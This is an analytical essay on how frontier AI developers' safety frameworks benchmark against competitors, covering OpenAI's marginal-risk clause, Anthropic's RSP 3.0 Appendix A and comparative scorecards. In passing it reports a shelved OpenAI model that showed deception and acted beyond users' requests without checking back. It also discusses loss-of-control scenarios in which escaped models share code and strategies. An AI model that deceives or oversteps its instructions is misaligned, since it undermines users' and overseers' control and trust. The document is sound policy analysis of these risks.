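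### The case for matching a weaker rival

If a terrorist can already get all the help he needs from a competitor's unprotected model, another developer doesn't make the world safer by blocking the same request, because the terrorist will go to the competitor. The risk from an attacker who knows the market and can switch freely depends only on the weakest safeguards available. This is why the clauses refer to a weaker rival rather than to the average.

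Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Developers could instead spend some of that money on work that does reduce risk, such as defences against whatever the rival has released. A careful developer that bears these costs alone may also lose customers to its careless rival, leaving more people using the less safe model.

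A written clause is also more honest than the likely alternative. Without one, a company under enough pressure could rewrite its framework or quietly interpret it more loosely. OpenAI has at least committed in advance to announcing and explaining any use of its clause.

The commercial part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that strong safeguards may leave a firm better prepared for regulation. The argument about attackers is more serious, but it depends on facts about the rival that a developer may be unable to learn.

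### Finding out how dangerous a rival's model is

A developer would first need to know that the rival's model is capable enough to be dangerous, which is difficult to judge even for the developer's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. Even with full access to the model, the company didn't announce that it believed the model had this capability until more than three weeks later.

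A competitor has much less access to a model than its developer does. To measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse a request, which may require a separate variant. Rivals don't normally share such variants, so a competitor would otherwise have to rely on what the rival has published, which may exaggerate the model's abilities or use tests that aren't comparable. Companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models by agreement, but a developer with poor safeguards has little reason to volunteer its models.

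When Anthropic was unsure about its own model, it assumed the worst and added protection, but under these clauses a developer that assumes the worst about a rival's model has a reason to lower its own safeguards.

The developer must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Some of the most important safeguards are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Someone testing the model from outside might never learn of this. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret for security reasons, or use different techniques that work equally well.

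The standard for comparison is also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes OpenAI's standard for High capability as "super vague" and the amount of assurance it requires as unclear. If OpenAI's own requirement is unclear, nobody can say precisely what would be comparable to it.

Developers could compare safeguards with much more confidence if they all let outside assessors examine their safeguards and published the results. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. But these assessments don't give OpenAI the reliable information about a rival's safeguards that the clause requires.

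Both tasks are far easier when the rival has released its model's weights, because anyone can test such a model and anyone with the right skills can remove its safeguards. A developer that points to an equally capable open-weights model therefore has fairly strong support, at least for its factual claims.

Bias makes this worse, because a company that wants to save money will be tempted to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. The security chiefs in the earlier interviews were likewise much happier with their own organisation's spending than with their peers'.

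### When a second unsafe model adds risk

Even a developer that knows the rival's model perfectly must show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", and Anthropic didn't define "small". How much the total risk would increase also depends on the kind of harm.

The companies' argument works best for misuse, but only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them and can easily switch to it. A would-be attacker might stay with a famous chatbot because he has never heard of the more dangerous alternative or can't run a downloaded model on his own computer.

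Suppose 100 people a year try to use AI for a serious attack. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time with the rival's model and 1% of the time with the firm's. If everyone can switch, all 100 use the rival's model, and 10 succeed whatever the firm does. The table shows what happens if some of them stay with the firm's model regardless, and the firm weakens its safeguards until attempts with its model succeed 9% of the time, still less often than with the rival's.

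| Attackers who stay with the firm's model | Successful attacks with strict safeguards | Successful attacks with lowered safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 30 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 33% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 104% |

The firm needs to know how many attackers would stay, and it probably has no idea. The most dangerous attackers are likely to be the best informed and the quickest to switch, so the table may overstate the extra harm. It may also understate the harm, because it does not account for attackers using more than one model. Williams and colleagues think a second unprotected model would probably give attackers some extra help, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

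The argument fails for accidents because the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 10 users per million each year, or 100 people. Another developer has better safeguards and harms only one user per million, but it has 100 million users, so it also harms 100 people. If it adopts the rival's safeguards, it will harm 1,000 people a year, and the total for the two companies will rise from 200 to 1,100.

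The accidents Williams and colleagues have in mind include bad health advice and damage to users' mental health. Most of these would fall outside OpenAI's clause, which covers only severe harm in the three tracked areas, so they are better evidence against comparing safety with competitors in general than against this clause.

For loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, Williams and colleagues imagine a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. Adding a second one roughly doubles the risk. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one model causes a disaster is

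1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

If strict safeguards had cut the second model's risk to 0.1%, the total would have been about 1.1%. The second developer's safeguards would reduce the total risk by almost exactly as much as they would if the first developer didn't exist. With ten risky models, the total is 9.6%.

The chances may not be independent, and if the two models would fail in the same circumstances for the same reason, the total could be nearer 1%. Williams and colleagues worry more that escaped models could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control together than separately. Either way, a model can escape without an attacker choosing it over a rival's, so the main argument for the clauses has little force here. Google therefore sensibly leaves competitors' safeguards out of its list for misalignment, while OpenAI's clause doesn't treat misalignment separately.

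### One careless firm

In the earlier example of five firms, four could fall to 11 if each had to stay only one point above the weakest. The effect of a competitor clause is easier to see if all five start at an adequate score of 70 and one then drops to 30.

If the other four firms aim for the median, they keep their safeguards as they are, because the median is still 70. It would take three careless firms to move it. But if the other four have a clause like Anthropic's old one, and they persuade themselves that the extra risk is small, they may all drop to 30. The clause makes the weakest comparable rival the reference, so a single firm can lower safeguards across the industry. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and think it possible unless a government intervenes.

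OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival offers limited protection because it doesn't specify a margin. If the rival scored 30, a score of 31 would satisfy it. If all four of the other firms made the same promise and dropped to 31, the industry's average would fall from 70 to 30.8, and no firm's safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a careless rival prevents the company from using the clause to become the weakest firm. The promise also stops the race just above the first careless firm, because no company can use the clause to go lower until another has gone lower without it. If the careless firm later improved to 50, OpenAI would have to go above 50 to keep its promise.

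The condition about overall risk is the stronger protection. If applied strictly, it would rule out a fall from 70 to 31 in most of the cases in the table. But OpenAI's own advisory group assesses that risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

The clause applies only when the rival's model is "comparable", so a developer can't invoke it over a careless company with a much weaker model, or when its own model is more capable than all the others. If a careless developer catches up, the leader can treat its own safeguards at that level of capability as optional. The clause therefore allows strict safeguards to lapse as a capability becomes common, which is also when more people can misuse it.

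Safety can also erode through small steps. Suppose each developer considers a 5% increase in total risk, measured against the models already on the market, too small to matter. If five developers each make three such increases, total risk rises to 1.05 to the fifteenth power, or about 2.1 times its original level. Each increase looks small because the baseline already includes the earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to this kind of "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help. A fixed baseline, such as a world without generative AI, would show the cumulative increase.

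Companies with different rules can also influence each other's decisions. Meta considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Another developer can then cite Meta's model as the comparable rival, even though it would not have made the same trade-off itself.

The law may limit some uses of these clauses. The EU's Code of Practice appears to permit comparisons with open models for security but is less clear about safety. A company that lowers a safeguard may also weaken its defence in court.

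### OpenAI holds back a model

No developer seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under its marginal-risk section, so the lack of an announcement is reasonably good evidence that it hasn't made one. For the other companies, the lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence. Google could accept weaker security because its competitors had, or Meta could decide that a model wasn't "uniquely enabling", without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI's ordinary judgements about baseline risk could also go unnoticed.

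OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026 rather than lowering them. In August, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's cyber capability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

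On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking back. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

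This is encouraging, because OpenAI judged the model against its own standard and accepted a delay, regardless of what its competitors were selling. But it doesn't test the clause well, because the problem was the model's own behaviour, and a rival's weaker safeguards are a poor excuse for that anyway. A harder test would be if OpenAI had a model with good but expensive misuse safeguards and a competitor released an equally capable one with none.

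OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a wider industry push to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Since OpenAI hasn't published its bar as a measurable level of risk, outsiders can't tell how high it is or whether the company set it partly by looking at its peers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI has also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the Astra decision, that developers should have to document the safety of any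 frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer can make such a case without mentioning its competitors, so a revised framework built around safety cases would have less need for the marginal-risk clause.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. If every developer met the same standard, none could cite a weaker rival as a reason to lower its safeguards. But even the least careful developer with a comparable model would have to agree, because OpenAI's current clause lets it lower its own safeguards if that one company's are weaker.

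## Anthropic's 2026 commitments to match its competitors

Anthropic once had a clause, much like OpenAI's, that let it lower its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. In February 2026 it replaced that clause with rules under which comparison with rivals mostly raises its obligations. It now promises less unilaterally, but promises to do more if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors turn out to be careful.

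### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This standard was absolute, though not numerical. It implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short, unless it invoked the policy's clause about rivals.

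Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and contains no such promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. The table summarises both, using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which dates from July and was still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December.

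| What AI systems could do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or better ones, including misuse filters and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
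| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the systems won't do this |
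| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor critical AI development, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and report the findings | A strong argument that no state, company insider or AI model will cause a catastrophe |

The two columns differ most in the last row. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. For automated research, it says only that it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be and that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which is just a peer benchmark.

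The recommendations don't depend on what competitors do, so they are still roughly an absolute standard, but competitors' behaviour now helps determine when Anthropic has to meet it.

### The three rules in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments about competitors. Two of its three rules concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated research.

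| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and is clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction in its own highly capable models, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has caught up |
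| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A clear lead would oblige Anthropic to meet its own recommendations even if no other company did. This could raise its practice well above the industry's, but only while the lead lasted. Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead, needs a year to build a convincing safety argument, and stops regarding its lead as significant once it falls to three months. It would delay for seven months, and then the commitment would lapse with five months of work still to do because a competitor was catching up, even though the model was no safer.

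The rule about careful competitors also raises standards, but it stops applying if even one of those competitors becomes careless. Suppose a safety score of 70 is adequate, Anthropic scores 60, and the three competitors with highly capable models score 75, 80 and 90. Anthropic must delay until it matches them. The policy doesn't specify whether it must match the weakest, the typical or the best of the three, but in each case it would have to reach at least 75. If the competitor at 75 then drops to 30, Anthropic no longer has to delay, although the other two are as safe as before. A rule based on the median would still require Anthropic to reach 80.

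The rule also becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of having strong measures and being able to prove it, the chance that all of them meet both conditions is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six.

Anthropic calls its commitment to match competitors' better safeguards "general upleveling". It applies to models at any level of capability, and a careless competitor can't block it. If Anthropic scores 80 on monitoring and 40 on security, and a competitor scores 40 and 70, Anthropic should try to raise its security to 70 and has no reason to weaken its monitoring. Its average would then rise from 60 to 75, compared with the competitor's 55. The rule can only raise Anthropic's safeguards toward the best that any competitor has, so they can still be inadequate if no competitor has a good enough safeguard to copy.

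The cost condition is a narrow loophole because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's. If Anthropic had strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring system was significantly better than its own, it would have to try to match that system even if doing so were expensive, provided a similar system would cost Anthropic about the same as it cost OpenAI. But Anthropic promises only to try, and it can keep releasing models in the meantime.

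If a careless competitor is close behind, only the upleveling rule still applies. Otherwise, Anthropic would rely on its own plans and judgement. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which has some value but doesn't commit it to pausing.

### From a high starting point to a low one

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes a change in Anthropic's starting level of safeguards, which is the review's most important point for peer comparison. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and will adopt the stronger safeguards only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

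These two commitments would be equivalent if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the situations in Appendix A applies.

An example shows how much the starting level matters when a company can rarely find out how careful its competitors are. Suppose strict safeguards score 70 and the ones the company would adopt alone score 50. There is a 50% chance that all its competitors are careful, and a 20% chance that it can find out whether they are. Under the old arrangement, the company starts at 70 and drops to 50 only if it establishes that a competitor is careless. That happens 10% of the time, so its average score is 68. Under the new arrangement, it starts at 50 and rises to 70 only if it establishes that all its competitors are careful. That also happens 10% of the time, so its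 average score is 52. With perfect information, both averages would be 60.

OpenAI's clause has the more cautious default when a company doesn't know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its own safeguards, so if it follows the clause, it will keep them high until it knows. Under Appendix A, Anthropic would do whatever it had already planned in that situation.

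However, the comparison overrates the old policy if Anthropic would never have kept its promise. A policy that scores 70 on paper does little good if the company abandons it as soon as it becomes hard to follow. This worry is the main argument for the new policy.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

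Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has given further reasons of his own. He thinks the old policy had started to distort Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for a long time, so its staff were under great pressure to conclude that the model had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led them to make unreasonable decisions.

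Karnofsky also thinks some of the old goals were out of reach. Protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced governments could take years, while Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within about two years. Staff facing an impossible target had little idea what to work on next. He credits the old policy with real improvements in protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because that goal was difficult but achievable. He wants more goals of that kind, even if meeting them wouldn't make the risk low.

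Karnofsky also does not expect a unilateral pause to persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused without such evidence might look alarmist, and Karnofsky believes some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can reliably specify them in advance.

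The point about distorted assessments is persuasive, but Appendix A brings back part of the problem. If Anthropic declares a model highly capable, it may have to delay under two of the three rules, so it again has a reason to avoid the declaration. That incentive is probably weaker than before because the conditions are so narrow. Karnofsky expects Appendix A to do little good or harm as written. He sees it mainly as a statement of intentions, and would rather have companies compete over the quality of their published risk assessments than over the wording of their policies.

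### What the critics feared

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change but became more positive as they studied it. They prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't keep, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, and they hope other companies will copy the upleveling rule.

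But they think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The promise made it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report admitting to high risk would attract much less attention. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if it believes collective action is the problem.

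Their worry about imitation is the most relevant to peer benchmarking. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. If Anthropic now calls its old commitments unrealistic, those companies may weaken theirs too, without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. A leader can lower an industry's practice this way even if no company's framework has a clause about its rivals.

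Some of Anthropic's supporters also lost trust in its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund point out that the clause about rivals had always made the pause conditional, but they agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The loss of trust also weakens the new commitments, because competitors would need to believe Anthropic's promises to match them safely.

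### Reporting absolute risk

The new policy partly guards against the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable because others are just as dangerous. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer did this, a series of small increases in risk would be harder to overlook.

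Anthropic must meet a stricter requirement if it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

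The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also explicitly approve the report. This is an advantage over OpenAI's clause, which leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

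The check has two weak points. First, the policy doesn't define a "major role" and leaves the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret unclear terms. Second, the trust's power is limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to private material. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

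The reports have also revealed problems that outsiders would probably not have found. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its classifiers, the filters that look for misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but now values them because Anthropic is revealing a lot that it didn't have to. The gap is also a reason to worry about Appendix A, because a company that can miss a hole in its own safeguards for most of a year will find it very hard to be confident about a competitor's.

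### The threshold announced in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For example, if models would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, by some measure of effective scale, doubling the rate means improving by a factor of 81 (9 × 9), which is two years of normal progress in one. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

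The August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) summarise METR's broader finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

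Zinner reports that Anthropic based its November decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, the company had written that it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements can both be true, because the earlier one was only about that model, while the decision was about where the company's research is heading.

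Anthropic doesn't seem to have declared any particular model highly capable. The policy uses that term only for a model that crosses the threshold, and it's unclear how the term applies when the company crosses the threshold because it expects faster progress. There also seems to be no public statement that any of the rules in Appendix A has taken effect.

Anthropic also does not seem to have reached the point where a Risk Report must compare it with its competitors. In August it rated the risk from automated research as low. Its ratings for two other threats had risen, but neither was above low, so there is little sign that Anthropic needed to cite its competitors' risks to justify going ahead.

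The announcement could still matter for the rule about a clear lead, which also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind or when it expected them. If one is imminent, a promise to delay depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the company in August as "essentially in the lead right now", but it is much easier to show that a company is ahead than to show that no competitor will soon catch up.

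Secrecy makes such evidence scarce. Anthropic removed forecasts for its future models from what METR could publish, as part of redactions meant to withhold information that might speed up competitors' work. That is a sensible precaution, but a competitor trying to apply the same rules to Anthropic would lack some of the most useful evidence. Companies could address this by all letting trusted evaluators see their private data and publish a judgement on their safeguards. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

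For now, Anthropic seems unlikely to slow down on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its pace of improving AI, but Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic won't do this alone. The company is moving ahead with the plans it made for itself. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The target, which didn't depend on competitors, was for the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks.

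## How AI developers' safety frameworks compare, and whether they are converging

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025. Every company can read its rivals' frameworks, so if developers copy one another's safety practices, the frameworks should show it. They contain much the same parts, but their promises differ widely in strength, and most are weak.

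### From one policy to twelve

METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it proposed such policies in 2023 and that Anthropic was the first to try one. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since done the same. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI now have frameworks. Several companies that made the promise have published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

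In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Most of the twelve companies therefore published theirs after promising governments they would. A dozen companies answering the same request, with the same early examples to work from, would probably produce similar documents, so the similarity isn't proof of copying.

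METR looked for nine elements in the safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set out when they will run tests, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. In total, the frameworks include 89 of a possible 108 elements (twelve companies times nine elements).

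Companies' safety frameworks can cover very different risks. Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, lists only biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, and it leaves out models that replicate themselves because it considers the research on that risk immature.

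### Who has copied whom

Developers rarely announce that they have copied a competitor, so most of the evidence is similar wording or similar timing.

Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, and OpenAI revised its own in April. Both companies choose which risks to track using a list of tests, including whether a risk is "net new" and whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Those phrases are unusual enough that OpenAI probably borrowed them from Meta, or both companies took them from the same source. Using these tests improved practice slightly, since most developers don't explain their choice of risks at all. But neither company explained why the risks it left out had failed the tests.

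In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger safeguards to new models within months of one another. Bengio and colleagues report that all three companies said they did so because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards clearly improved safety practice, but it is harder to say whether the companies were imitating one another, because they had models of similar ability and would have run into the problem at about the same time.

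Outsiders also tell companies to copy each other. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after reporters revealed that the policy restricted what former staff could say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies, advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to "match OpenAI's transparency standard". A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published its policy, Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details, and xAI had published nothing. Three of the four had moved toward the best peer's level of disclosure, but even the leading policies were weak, scoring close to zero on how the company would investigate a complaint.

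Some of the copying between developers probably weakened their frameworks. Anthropic broadened its clause about careless rivals in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all made some of their own obligations depend on what other companies did. This weakened the companies' commitments, though not necessarily their safety practices.

A good practice can also disappear without spreading. OpenAI's first framework set up a team to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Its current framework doesn't include such a team, and no other developer has adopted the idea.

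Companies also compare themselves with their rivals to win customers. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained in 2026 about companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differed only marginally on the largest risks. Even if such a claim is true, a customer can't tell from it whether any of the products is safe enough.

### Scoring the frameworks against older industries

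In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 outside criteria rather than against each other. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers the subject partially, 50% if it covers it moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

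The table sets the overall scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

| Company | METR's elements | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
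| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18%. The six companies whose frameworks have all nine elements score from 18% to 34%, so a framework can include every usual element and still commit the company to very little. For example, METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge these conditions with phrases such as "as appropriate".

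Companies that used these scores as a peer benchmark would still score low. If the five companies below the median rose to it and the others did not change, the industry average would rise from about 19% to 21.5%. If every company matched Anthropic's score, the average would be 34%.

A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, according to Stelling and colleagues. This peer ceiling is three times the median score. The next table breaks it down by group and adds the best score any single company achieved in each.

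| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The good provisions are spread across many companies' frameworks. A company that copied Anthropic's sections on governance and treatment and OpenAI's on identification and analysis would score 37.5%, barely better than Anthropic alone. To reach 54%, it would have to choose provisions from all twelve frameworks, including a risk committee and annual outside audits from G42, named risk owners from Microsoft and regular safety drills from NVIDIA. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score goes to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A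 developer that compared itself only with its closest rivals would miss those provisions.

### What copying could and couldn't fix

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because companies haven't adopted known practices. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and at least one AI company has written down a decent version of most such arrangements, which the others could copy right away. Seven of the twelve companies don't mention internal audit of their AI risk management.

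For risk analysis, developers may need to invent new practices rather than copy existing ones. A company that copied everything worth copying from its peers would score at most 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. A developer needs that definition before it can stop relying on peer comparison, but no peer has one to copy.

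The same is true of some of the most serious risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Companies did much better on security, where the highest score for protecting models from theft was 74%, probably because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity.

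The best practice that benchmarking can find also depends on who counts as a peer. All twelve companies in the study scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The best available practice on this point was at Z.ai, which isn't in the study because it has no framework. Z.ai has let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, according to the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

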